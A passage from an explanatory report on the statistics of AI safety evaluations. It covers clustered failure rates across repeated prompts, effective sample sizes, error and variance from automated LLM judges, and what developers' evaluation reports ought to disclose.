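Sampling each prompt many times finds prompts that fail only occasionally, but adds little to an estimate of the average failure rate across prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater tested 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, with five outputs per prompt in one run and 150 in another. For the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of outputs were unsafe in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output rose from 771 to 1,554.

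A beta-binomial model with a ρ of about 0.63 fits the first run and predicts about 1,460 failing prompts in the second run, close to the actual number. With that ρ, the effective sample size is about 8,100 for five outputs per prompt and about 9,000 for 150, so generating 30 times as many outputs increases it by just 11%. Even these figures hold only if prompts with the same intent are independent.

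Repeating prompts is worth the extra queries when the evaluator needs each prompt's elicitation probability, for example, to forecast the riskiest queries. The model must generate a new response for each repeat. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied language models as judges and found that an intermediary service had initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments. Had this gone unnoticed, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

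Running every prompt 150 times took about 850,000 outputs per model. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore examined whether they could use the first run to choose which prompts to retest. For Qwen, 4,923 prompts had no failures in five outputs, and 16.0% of them failed in the longer run. They trained a decision-tree model to predict failures from the prompts' wording and embeddings, using only the outcomes of the first run. Among the tenth of these prompts that the model ranked as riskiest, 40.8% later failed. For a second language model, Gemma 3n E4B, 3.8% of the prompts with no failures in the first run later failed, compared with 7.1% of the riskiest tenth.

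A simpler method ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 2.40 times the average share of later failures, compared with 2.54 times for the decision-tree model. The correlation between similar prompts that makes an average rate less certain also makes failures easier to find here.

Some of the later failures may be mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 outputs. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 1,000 at random, 14% of prompts that produce only safe outputs would appear to fail at least once in 150 outputs. The low figure for Gemma suggests random errors were rarer than one in 1,000. But if the judge repeatedly misjudged certain kinds of prompt, the ranking would learn to place those prompts high too.

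Evaluators can also stop repeating a prompt once its result is clear. In nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned repeats, Pilditch's stopping software would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the overall score by at most 2.2 percentage points. The lowest score was about 5%, so these results do not show how many runs the method would skip when failures are much rarer.

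### Errors that more clusters cannot remove

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and an automated judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs. The measured rate will be about 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. If the judge makes the same errors in every cluster, testing more clusters will make the estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 0.1%.

A judge tends to repeat its errors, so asking it again is not enough to correct them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* applies the beta-binomial model to these repeated errors, treating the verdicts on each item as a cluster. Each item's chance of a positive verdict follows a beta distribution whose mean depends on whether the item's true label is positive, as it is for a correct answer.

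The paper compares this model with a version that treats repeated verdicts as independent given the true label. In 42 combinations of judge, instructions and dataset, the independent version's 95% interval for the false-positive rate never contained the rate calculated from human labels. When a judge is consistently wrong about an item, all ten verdicts agree, and the independent version treats that agreement as evidence of accuracy. The beta-binomial intervals contained the rate in 90% of cases on one dataset and 57% on a harder one. Most of the misses on the harder dataset came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

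Human labels helped more than repeats. Where judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. However, the researchers used the true labels to choose a balanced subset, which an evaluator could not do in practice.

Using several judges can reveal how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of an average score into parts. With N items and M judges, the main terms include

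σ²(item)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × judge)/(NM).

The second term does not shrink as N grows. On 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's instructions contributed less than 0.5%.

Messing also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, to simulate evaluations with a single judge and one set of instructions. Ordinary 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. But with 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because the additional data narrowed them around the single judge's average.

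For AILuminate, Messing estimates that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges vary, and Messing notes that checking whether they are correct is a separate task that requires labelled data. The wording of the instructions may also matter more in other evaluations. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a judge with fixed instructions measures only the randomness of its output, not the error due to the wording.

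If a judge is equally wrong about two models, the error largely cancels when an evaluator compares them, but judges may favour one model's style. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) grades models relative to one another and warns that this does not remove errors that vary with the length and format of responses.

Anand shows that such differences limit what a single judge can establish. If σ²(s) is the variance between models and σ²(sj) the variance from judges favouring different models, the reliability of a comparison with one judge cannot exceed

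σ²(s)/[σ²(s) + σ²(sj)],

however many items it uses. On the benchmark MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.80 for a panel of six current judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking judges to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each separately, raised the ceiling to 0.99 in Anand's tests. However, models won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, so evaluators should present each pair in both orders.

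To estimate a failure rate, evaluators need people to check some of the judge's decisions. In the 200-template test, the judge flagged 40 of 10,000 outputs, and experts could review all 40 to remove false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find. If experts checked 300 random outputs that the judge had passed and found no failures, up to 1% of passed outputs could be failures, which is 2.5 times the measured rate of 0.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates can be unstable when people have checked few outputs, and that a judge's error rates may differ from one model to another.

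### What to report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for tests that find no harmful outputs. The fields include the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of outputs per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size and two upper bounds, one of which allows for clustering. The evaluator also has to state the strongest claim the test supports.

Kaur's template also includes how often the test would succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and how often against an acceptable one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five independent unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

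The Claude 2 model card gives enough information to calculate the interval for independent prompts but not to calculate ρ, so the template's fields for the effective sample size and the adjusted bound would have to stay blank.

The template's formula for the effective sample size could also cause an error here. It divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per prompt, so n has to be the total number of outputs. With a ρ of 0.5, the 1,640 responses have an effective sample size of about 550, as calculated earlier. An evaluator who followed the template and entered the 328 prompts as n would get 109, which is too low because taking five responses per prompt does not make the prompts any less independent of one another.

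The template has no fields for the number of clusters, their sizes or the failures in each. Readers need these to recalculate the interval or to see whether one template caused most of the failures. If the 40 failures in the 200-template test came from ten templates with four failures each, a short report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and failure rule | One query, which fails if the output contains an invented citation |
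| Selection of clusters | 200 prompt templates, chosen with probability proportional to traffic |
| Cluster sizes | 50 queries each |
| Failures per cluster | None in 190 templates, four in each of ten |
| ρ | 0.058, estimated from these results |
| Naive 95% interval | 0.28% to 0.52% |
| Clustered 95% interval | 0.16% to 0.64% |
| Totals for checking | Σk_c² = 160, Σk_c m_c = 2,000, Σm_c² = 500,000 |
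| Judging | Judge model and instructions, with the number of outputs people checked and the errors they found |

If the same test had found no failures, the report would instead list 95% upper bounds from the beta-binomial model for several assumed values of ρ, such as 0.03% for ρ = 0, 0.09% for ρ = 0.1 and 0.33% for ρ = 0.5.

Published reports fall well short of this. None of the nine developer disclosures in Kaur's preliminary review described dependence, and only one result gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. According to Messing, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same problems and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such intervals omit the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

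That omission can change how readers interpret a ranking. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

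Research papers often omit even basic information. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Yang (2026) argues in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that reports based on automated judges should also estimate how much the judges' errors depend on one another.
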